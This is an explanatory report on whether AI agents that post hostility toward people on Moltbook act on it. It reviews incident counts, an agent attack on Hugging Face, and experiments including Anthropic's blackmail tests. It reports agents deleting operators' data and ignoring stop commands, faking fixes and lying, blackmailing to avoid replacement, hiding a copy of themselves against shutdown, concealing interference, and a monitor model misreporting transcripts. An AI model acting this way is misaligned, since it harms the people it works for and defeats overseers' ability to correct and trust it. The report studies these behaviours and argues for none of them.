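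Some of the researchers' methods could have turned up hostility by accident. The labels for the agents' motives were not limited to a fixed list that left out hostility, as far as the account of the method shows, and none of the reported labels mentions a grudge. The researchers also asked a model to look through the transcripts for anything interesting. It found conflicts between agents, though many of its other claims did not hold up. In one transcript, an agent whose shared files had changed suspected another agent of being "reckless or malign", in METR's paraphrase.

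The search for deception of people found little. A few agents wrote harmless-sounding descriptions of harmful changes to Hugging Face's code, and a model that reviewed the results judged that reasoning about how to avoid detection by people was rare and weak. Open contempt in a large share of the transcripts would probably have been noticed during this work, but a few bitter remarks could easily have been missed in more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long.

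The investigation's findings also call for caution because the researchers had too much text to read themselves and relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had also powered some of the attackers. These agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that a disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious and deceptive. The researchers noticed no lies, but METR says it could not be confident of catching them. Agents that took the attackers' side might also have described ugly remarks more kindly than a person would.

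OpenAI set the dates and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. These did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behavior, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so many of the published passages are paraphrases. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

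### How often agents defy their operators

The attack was one event at one company. The best public count of smaller cases comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, where Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected reports from X. They counted both scheming in the strict sense, which has to be covert, and "scheming-related" behavior, which can be misaligned (contrary to what people intended) without being hidden, or hidden without being clearly misaligned. An agent that openly ignores an order can therefore be included.

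The researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI, used words for deception or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap model did the first filtering, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the remaining 183,420 posts. The researchers merged duplicate reports to reach the 698 incidents, one of which accounted for 112 posts.

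To test the scoring, two people rated 52 of the posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the model's agreement with their combined rating was 0.77. This is a good result, but the set was small and the researchers had picked it to include examples of each behavior, so it is weaker evidence of accuracy on the full collection, where real incidents were rare. If the model wrongly accepted one irrelevant post in 400, about 450 of the 895 reports that passed would be false alarms. The instruction to assume a mundane error if in doubt should have reduced such mistakes, but 516 of the 698 incidents received only the lowest score that counted.

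Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first filter grew only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not claim that models became more inclined to misbehave. Several more capable agents, including OpenClaw, came out during those months, and more people were using them and reporting what they did.

The Centre recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 in total, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The headline gives 1,664 as the figure for 2026, but DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026) describes it as the running total up to 9 August. DoNews also reports a record average of 11.3 incidents a day over the 30 days to 7 August. The DoNews item is labelled as AI-written, so its details are less certain.

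Incidents nearly doubled from June to July, but July's average of about 9.9 a day was close to the average of 10.0 for the month to 12 March. If the Centre's method stayed the same, July was roughly a return to the late-winter level after a quieter June.

These counts miss many incidents because X attracts technology professionals, many people can't share what happens at work, and dull failures are less likely to be posted than shocking ones. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number is almost certainly higher. They can't turn their count into a rate because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident during the same months.

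### How many of those incidents involved hostility

Nobody has published a figure for how many of the 698 incidents involved expressed hostility. Shaffer Shane and colleagues gave the scoring model detailed definitions of misalignment, concealment and harm, none of which mentions hostility. They also told it to discount jokes, memes and long role-play about AI being conscious or "breaking free", so a hostile rant with no accompanying action would score close to zero. An agent that ranted and then did documented damage could still be counted, but the total would not distinguish it from agents that voiced no hostility.

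The paper's main table describes 26 separate incidents, and only MJ Rathbun's involves an agent attacking a person in words. The table doesn't describe any agent as showing contempt for people in general. These examples give only a rough idea, because the descriptions are a sentence or two long and might leave out a hostile remark. The researchers also chose the incidents to illustrate types of scheming, so they can't be used to calculate a percentage.

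Where the examples include a reason, it is usually an ordinary one. A coding agent invented data to make a broken dashboard look fixed and said it had done so "so you'd stop being angry". Another, while building a demonstration account with realistic data, edited the live database to give the account a paid subscription, though nobody had asked for an upgrade. Both agents were trying to finish a job or satisfy their operator, and deceived or disobeyed people along the way.

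### Agents that deleted their operators' data

The incident behind the 112 posts involved an OpenClaw agent with access to the email of its operator, Summer Yue. The agent deleted or archived hundreds of messages and kept going despite several commands to stop. It later acknowledged that it had violated her instructions. If the agent had also written on Moltbook that humans were obsolete, its behavior would have looked like a revolt.

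Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran a single command that deleted everything a live service was running on, including a database with two and a half years of student work. Google's Antigravity tool erased a drive that held years of photographs and client work, and the loss may have been permanent.

Such losses were common enough that Shaffer Shane and colleagues had to correct their method for merging duplicates. It had combined six reports of Claude deleting data into one incident, but a manual check showed six separate events between December and March. In one, the agent deleted user accounts without asking for confirmation. In another, a script meant to tidy bookmarks removed about ten times as many as the operator wanted.

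The same check separated several incidents involving Replit, whose agent writes and runs software. In one, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a period when nobody was supposed to change anything. In another, it wiped a project's code during a test and lied about it.

Companies that build these tools have had the same trouble. Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon's cloud division used internally, decided to delete and rebuild an environment it was working on, which caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon has not published the full details.

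The evidence for most of these cases is an operator's post with a screenshot, which is weaker than a full transcript but much stronger than an agent's boast. Shaffer Shane and colleagues caution that the most serious losses may have happened because agents misread instructions or failed to foresee consequences. They found that most of the harm in their collection was minor or easy to reverse. But carelessness can't fully explain an agent that ignores an order to stop, or one in their collection that was blocked from deleting files and found another way to delete them.

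### What the absence of hostile words is worth

A lack of hostile posts is little evidence that an agent is safe. Agents have deleted data, deceived operators and broken into another company's servers in cases with no reports of hostile words. A search of OpenAI's message board for plans to cheat the scorer would have found thousands of messages, even though a search for threats against people might well have found none.

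Many of the 698 incidents were accidents, such as an agent wiping a drive by mistake, and have no bearing on how agents that despise people behave. In the Hugging Face attack, however, agents wrote that they were exceeding their authority, kept going for days and organized hundreds of others. Agents can evidently do deliberate harm on a large scale without hating people, if the harm seems to serve a goal.

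Cases of serious harm by agents that voiced no hostility don't show whether hostile agents are more likely to do harm. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 agents post hostile messages and that 1,000 of the 100,000 do serious harm. If five of the hostile agents do harm, the rate is 1% among both hostile agents and the rest. If 50 do, a hostile agent is about ten times as likely as any other to do harm, even though 95% of the agents that do harm posted nothing hostile.

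The Centre's count is not enough to distinguish these two situations because it records incidents but not the agents that behaved well or each agent's posting history. OpenAI's records are more promising because they include both the messages and the actions of about 1,200 agents. Someone with access could search the messages for contempt and compare the actions of the agents that expressed it with those of the rest.

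The damage each agent did, or chose not to do, would be a better measure for that comparison than whether it joined the attack, since nearly all the established users of the board joined. The agent that could have deleted Hugging Face's machines gave an ethical reason for leaving them alone, and an agent with real contempt for people might have deleted them.

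## Why hostile posts are seldom followed by acts

Nobody appears to have compared the actions of agents that post hostile messages with those of other agents. But experiments on language models and the design of agent software suggest several reasons why confirmed cases are scarce. A model's words may reveal little about how it will behave. Agents also tend to post and work at different times, and only a few files carry information between the two activities. An agent may lack the means to carry out a threat, or its model may refuse to. Agents may also have acted on their posts without anyone noticing.

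### What models say about themselves

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected, then measured how often they did. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without extra reasoning, on nine sets of tests that covered behavior such as lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules. The models' estimates had an average correlation of 0.04 with their real behavior, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

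Showing a model the exact test questions raised the figure to 0.24, but asking it the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" gave a similar figure (0.28). The models seem to have been describing AI systems in general rather than themselves. A hostile post may likewise reflect a model's idea of what an AI would write on a site for AIs.

The errors also tended to be in the models' favor. Their estimates of harmful behavior were about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, so an agent's friendly words are poor evidence that it is safe. A hostile post goes against this tendency, so it might be more informative than a friendly one, but nobody appears to have tested that.

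Personality tests and questionnaires don't predict what agents do much better than posts do. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.11 between the traits agents showed and their scores on a personality test. *AgentHabit* (2026), which covers 14 models and 23 habits, found that models' answers only partly matched what they did in tasks.

Even a stable preference may not affect a model's work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this in seven models. Each model chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. Rankings built from these choices predicted the models' other choices with 94% accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They were told that if a piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that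 the model had ranked either high or low.

When a model was promised a high-ranked outcome for its writing, AI judges that could not see the promise preferred the result 51.2% of the time, about what chance would produce. When the prompt simply urged the model to do well, they preferred the result 76.8% of the time. An agent could likewise post contempt for people every day without handling its operator's email any worse.

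In the same experiment, however, when the prize was funding for a harmful cause, the judges preferred the work to pieces written with no prize only 40.5% of the time. The models appear to have done worse work for causes that their training had taught them to oppose. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. So an agent's contempt for people might affect the advice it gives about them but not how well it sorts invoices.

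### Words and behavior on Moltbook

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for the site's first month. They used software that scores similarity in meaning to compare each agent's posts and comments with its description of itself, and set the threshold for a match so that only 5% of random pairings would pass. Just 5.83% of posts and 11.03% of comments passed, so the posts matched the agents' descriptions hardly better than chance. The match weakened after an agent's most upvoted post, which suggests that agents followed whatever the site rewarded.

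This measure is crude because it compares topics, not attitudes. An agent that describes itself as a coding assistant can express contempt for people while writing about code. More than half of the posts in the data were machine-readable commands for trading a token, which would match almost no agent's description. Still, if an agent's posts differ this much from its own description, its work for its operator could easily differ just as much from its posts.

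Feng and colleagues also studied conflicts between agents. Most hostile comments received no reply, and the replies they did receive were mostly neutral, so agents tended to drop a conflict instead of escalating it. But hostility did spread within threads, with hostile comments making up 13.7% of comments under hostile posts and 3.6% under ordinary ones. These findings concern only conflicts between agents, and an agent that ignores an insult from another agent might still act against a person.

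### Anthropic's blackmail tests

Models have done serious harm in experiments that gave them tools and a motive. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes the best-known of these experiments, which tested 16 models from several companies in 2025. Each model played Alex, an agent that could read all of a fictional company's email and send messages without approval. Alex was told to serve American interests. The emails revealed that the company was moving away from that goal, that an executive named Kyle planned to replace Alex that afternoon, and that Kyle was having an affair.

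The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail looked like the only option. Colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, and the rest of the board was out of reach. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. Llama 4 Maverick did not do so at all with this prompt. The results for Claude Opus 4 show how much the situation mattered:

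| Situation | Blackmail rate, Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|
| Threat of replacement and a conflict with the company's goals | 96% |
| The same, with an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage | 37% |
| Threat of replacement only | 86% |
| Neither threat nor conflict | 0% |
| Threat of replacement, in runs where the model said the situation was real | 55.1% |
| Threat of replacement, in runs where the model said it was a test | 6.5% |

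The last two rows come from 500 runs in which the prompt included an instruction to decide first whether the situation was a test. The model labeled it a test about three times as often as it labeled it real.

These prompts did not give the models a low opinion of people. The models did harm because it protected their goal or their continued operation, and no model blackmailed anyone when there was no threat or conflict. An agent that writes a manifesto on a scheduled visit to Moltbook is usually under no such pressure, because nobody is about to replace it and hurting its operator would not help with any job it has. This may be the simplest reason hostile posts are seldom followed by acts.

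Newer tests found large differences between models. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 35 workplace scenarios, running each scenario 25 times per model. Every scenario contained a threat to the agent and an opportunity to misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never misbehaved, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often.

The blackmail tests are also evidence that what models write is at least partly connected to what they do. In the examples Anthropic published, the models wrote out the plan, often admitted that it was unethical, and then carried it out. A model's statements about a specific act just before taking it are probably a much better guide to its behavior than its forum posts from the day before.

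### How later models did

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. Some of this improvement may come from models recognizing the test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of suspecting a test.

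Lynch and colleagues also wrote new scenarios. In one, a fictional AI company tells an agent to go ahead with an experiment the agent has objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. But open interference was common. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 of 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11. The researchers warn against ranking models by these rates because they had searched for scenarios in which particular models would fail.

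Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether an agent acts on an attitude it has already voiced. The agent found earlier objections attributed to it in the project's messages and acted in line with them. But the researchers had written those objections, which expressed concern for an AI system's welfare, not contempt for people. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can act on an old position it finds in the record, but not that agents act on their hostile posts.

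In a scenario based on the MJ Rathbun case, Gemini was told to accept a shutdown gracefully. Instead, it copied its own memory files and kept a hidden copy after its operator told it to remove the public one.

### When training changes both words and acts

If training that changes how a model acts also changes what it says, or the reverse, then its words and acts are connected. The evidence for this is mixed. Researchers who retrained models on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, found that the models then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humans. The retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers in roughly 20% of cases. These results come largely from conversations, so they don't establish what such a model would do with access to a shell and an email inbox.

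Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that training on conversations alone can change what a model does with tools. Claude Sonnet 4 initially misbehaved in 22% of runs across three tests, including the blackmail scenario. Training it on examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model used no tools and advised people about their own dilemmas, worked just as well.

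In a different experiment, training changed what a model said without making it act less harmfully. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow five rules, including a preference for American companies and one for certain cheeses. The trained models nearly always picked the American company and the preferred cheese, and the versions that had learned a reason for the rules gave that reason. But on a test of harmful acts by agents, two of the three trained versions did harm somewhat more often than the original model, and the third did so about as often.

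Hostile posts and harmful acts may also both come from science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude Sonnet 4 treated the tests as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in fiction. If so, the science fiction that Mollick blamed for the tone of Moltbook also influenced how the model acted. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. OpenClaw operators routinely give their agents new names and characters, so their agents may be less restrained than the same models in an ordinary chat.

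On balance, AI agents' acts do differ from their words, to a degree that depends on the model and its training. This is a good reason not to expect a particular hostile post to lead to an act, but it doesn't show that none ever will.

### What connects a post to later work

Suppose the timer starts an agent at 3 a.m., and the agent reads Moltbook and posts that people are obsolete. At 9 a.m. the operator asks it to sort some invoices. The model starts the new session with the persona file, the memory files and the request. If none of these expresses contempt for people, the model has no record of the post and sorts the invoices as it would have anyway.

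Contempt could still reach the second session through the persona file, a note in memory or the agent's old posts. A tendency toward contempt that came from training would be present even without these, because the same model runs both sessions.

Stored goals can affect what an agent does later. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that a later session acted on a harmful goal from an earlier one in 58% of runs when the first session's instructions stated the goal outright, and in 18% when they described only the agent's values. An agent that writes its contempt into its files is therefore more worrying than one that only posts it. Nobody appears to have counted how often hostile agents on Moltbook wrote their contempt into their files.

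Timed runs and ordinary requests are not always separate. Until OpenClaw's developers replaced the heartbeat, the software hid its timed prompts from the operator's chat history, which suggests that the two sometimes shared a session. In a shared session, a post the model wrote at 3 a.m. could still be in its context when it handled a request at 9 a.m.

A bigger problem with the explanation that agents forget their posts between sessions is that an agent usually has its tools while it is posting. If it can reach its operator's files, it could delete them in the same run in which it writes its manifesto. Separate sessions can explain why an agent's contempt doesn't affect its work the next day, but not why it takes no hostile action while posting.

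### Missing means and refusals

A lack of means can explain why no agent carried out a "total purge", but not why so few are known to have harmed their own operators. An agent needs only shell access and an email account to do that. *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study of OpenClaw agents, lists eight harmful cases out of 16, so these agents could do damage. If a lack of means were the main reason, there should be records of hostile agents trying and failing. ChaosGPT is the only well-known example, and its programmer had told it to try.

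A more plausible explanation is that models refuse to carry out harmful acts. A model may write a manifesto because it takes the task as fiction, and then decline to delete someone's files because that is plainly harmful. In the tests by Khursheed and colleagues, the original gpt-oss-20b gave no harmful answers to a standard set of dangerous requests. ChaosGPT's second agent also refused to help look for weapons.

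But refusals aren't reliable. In an extreme version of Anthropic's 2025 test, Kyle was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the agent could cancel the emergency alert. The prompt allowed this only for false alarms, but most of the ten models in the results did it at least some of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did it in 94% of runs. Anthropic calls the scenario extremely contrived, but it shows that the models that canceled the alert had no absolute rule against causing a death.

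Further training can also remove refusals. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering dangerous requests written in a particular style, and its rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82%. The models that had learned the five rules, which included avoiding harm, took longer to reach about the same rate. In 92% of their harmful answers, they first argued that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. Anyone who runs an open model can retrain it, so some agents on Moltbook may have had weaker safeguards than the large companies' models.

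Also, a model can refuse only what it recognizes as harmful. *AM-Bench* found that models sometimes did harm when their written reasoning did not show full awareness of the situation. Wiping a folder or forwarding an email looks like routine office work, so a model might not object to it as it would to a request about weapons. Refusal therefore probably prevents the most extreme acts that hostile posts call for, but does less to prevent the minor ones an agent could carry out.

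### Acts that nobody notices

Some agents may have acted on their posts without anyone finding out. The evidence would be in transcripts on the operators' computers, and few operators read them. An operator who did find something might keep quiet because they are embarrassed, their employer forbids talking about it, or they could be liable for harm the agent did to someone else. Public counts of incidents also depend heavily on what people choose to post on X.

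An agent may also hide the act. In the published transcript of the scenario by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini wrote a cheerful status report that left out its interference. It admitted the interference only after a colleague asked direct questions. An operator who hadn't asked would have had no reason to suspect anything.

Using a second AI to read the transcripts helps only if it reports honestly. Lynch and colleagues gave models transcripts in which another model had refused instructions on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had followed them. The correct answer was always no. Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly 85.6% of the time when told that a "no" would be used to train such refusals out of future models, and 16.7% of the time when told the opposite. A stricter definition of following instructions reduced the first figure to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to answer.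 The models were protecting behavior they treated as right, so they might not cover for an agent that despised people.

There may also be no good place to report such acts. On 14 November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) wrote on the social network Mastodon that harassment by AI agents, both intended and unintended, was likely to become more common. He linked to Shambaugh's account of MJ Rathbun and asked, "Is anyone collecting examples?" The AI Incident Database accepts reports of this kind and lists the MJ Rathbun case, but nobody appears to keep a register that matches what agents post with what they do.

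Underreporting explains the small number of known acts less well when there is an obvious victim, such as Shambaugh, than when the act is sloppy work, a deleted file or a private message to a stranger.

### How much the lack of known cases proves

A simple model gives a rough estimate of the effect of unnoticed acts. Suppose each of n hostile posts leads to a matching act with probability p, and people notice any such act with probability d. Each post then produces a known case with probability pd, so the chance that n posts produce no known case is (1 − pd)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−npd) when pd is small.

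The largest value of p that is still reasonably consistent with no known cases is the one that makes this chance 5%. Because e⁻³ is about 0.05, this happens when npd is about 3, which gives:

**p ≈ 3 / (nd)**

Saying with 95% confidence that p is no higher than this means that if p were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no cases.

Zhang and colleagues counted 646 anti-human posts on Moltbook. If people notice every act, the upper limit on the share of these posts followed by acts is 0.46%, or about three posts. If people notice one act in ten, the limit is 4.6%, so about 30 acts could have gone unnoticed. If they notice one in a hundred, the limit is 46%, which rules out very little. Nobody knows what share of acts people notice (d), but it is probably much higher for public attacks than for deleted files.

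The calculation also wrongly assumes that the 646 posts are independent chances for an agent to act. Ten hostile posts by one agent are closer to one chance than to ten, because they share a persona file, a model and an operator. One operator can also run many agents. In the same data, a single operation published an identical token-trading command 2,411 times under 136 names. Li's 118 identical posts titled "No more humans" are a similar case, and they make up 18% of the 646 if the keyword search picked up all of them.

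Posts that people wrote themselves have to come out of n too, because they say nothing about whether an agent acts on its own words. So do jokes, if the aim is to learn about agents that express real contempt. The number of agents behind the 646 posts is not public, so the lower rows of this table are only illustrations:

| Independent chances to act (n) | Limit on p if people notice every act | If they notice one in ten |
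|---|---|---|
| 646 (every post counts) | 0.46% | 4.6% |
| 323 (people wrote half the posts) | 0.93% | 9.3% |
| 200 (200 agents wrote them all) | 1.5% | 15% |
| 100 (200 agents, half of them run by hand) | 3% | 30% |

The limit holds only if there is no confirmed case among the 646 posts, and nobody appears to have traced what their authors did next. MJ Rathbun, for example, joined Moltbook early. If someone found that it wrote one of these posts, and that the post explained its attack on Shambaugh, the 3 in the formula would become about 4.7, and the first limit would rise from 0.46% to 0.73%.

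A larger sample would lower the limit, and researchers have since collected more than 4 million Moltbook posts. Li found that 0.14% of posts were anti-human after the February restart. At that rate, the larger collection would contain about 5,600 anti-human posts. With no known cases, the limit would be about 0.05% if people notice every act and 0.5% if they notice one in ten. But nobody has counted the hostile posts in that collection, and the same doubts about shared operators and human authors would apply.

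Because p is an average, even if it is at most 0.46%, a few agents with hostile persona files and wide access could still be very likely to act, as long as most of the others were only joking.

Measuring d instead of guessing it would help most. Researchers could pick 200 agents that had posted something hostile and ask their operators for the full transcripts of the following month. If all the operators agreed and no transcript showed a matching act, the upper limit would be about 1.5%, with hardly any allowance needed for acts that nobody noticed. Some operators would refuse, most likely those with something to hide, so the researchers would also have to report how many did.
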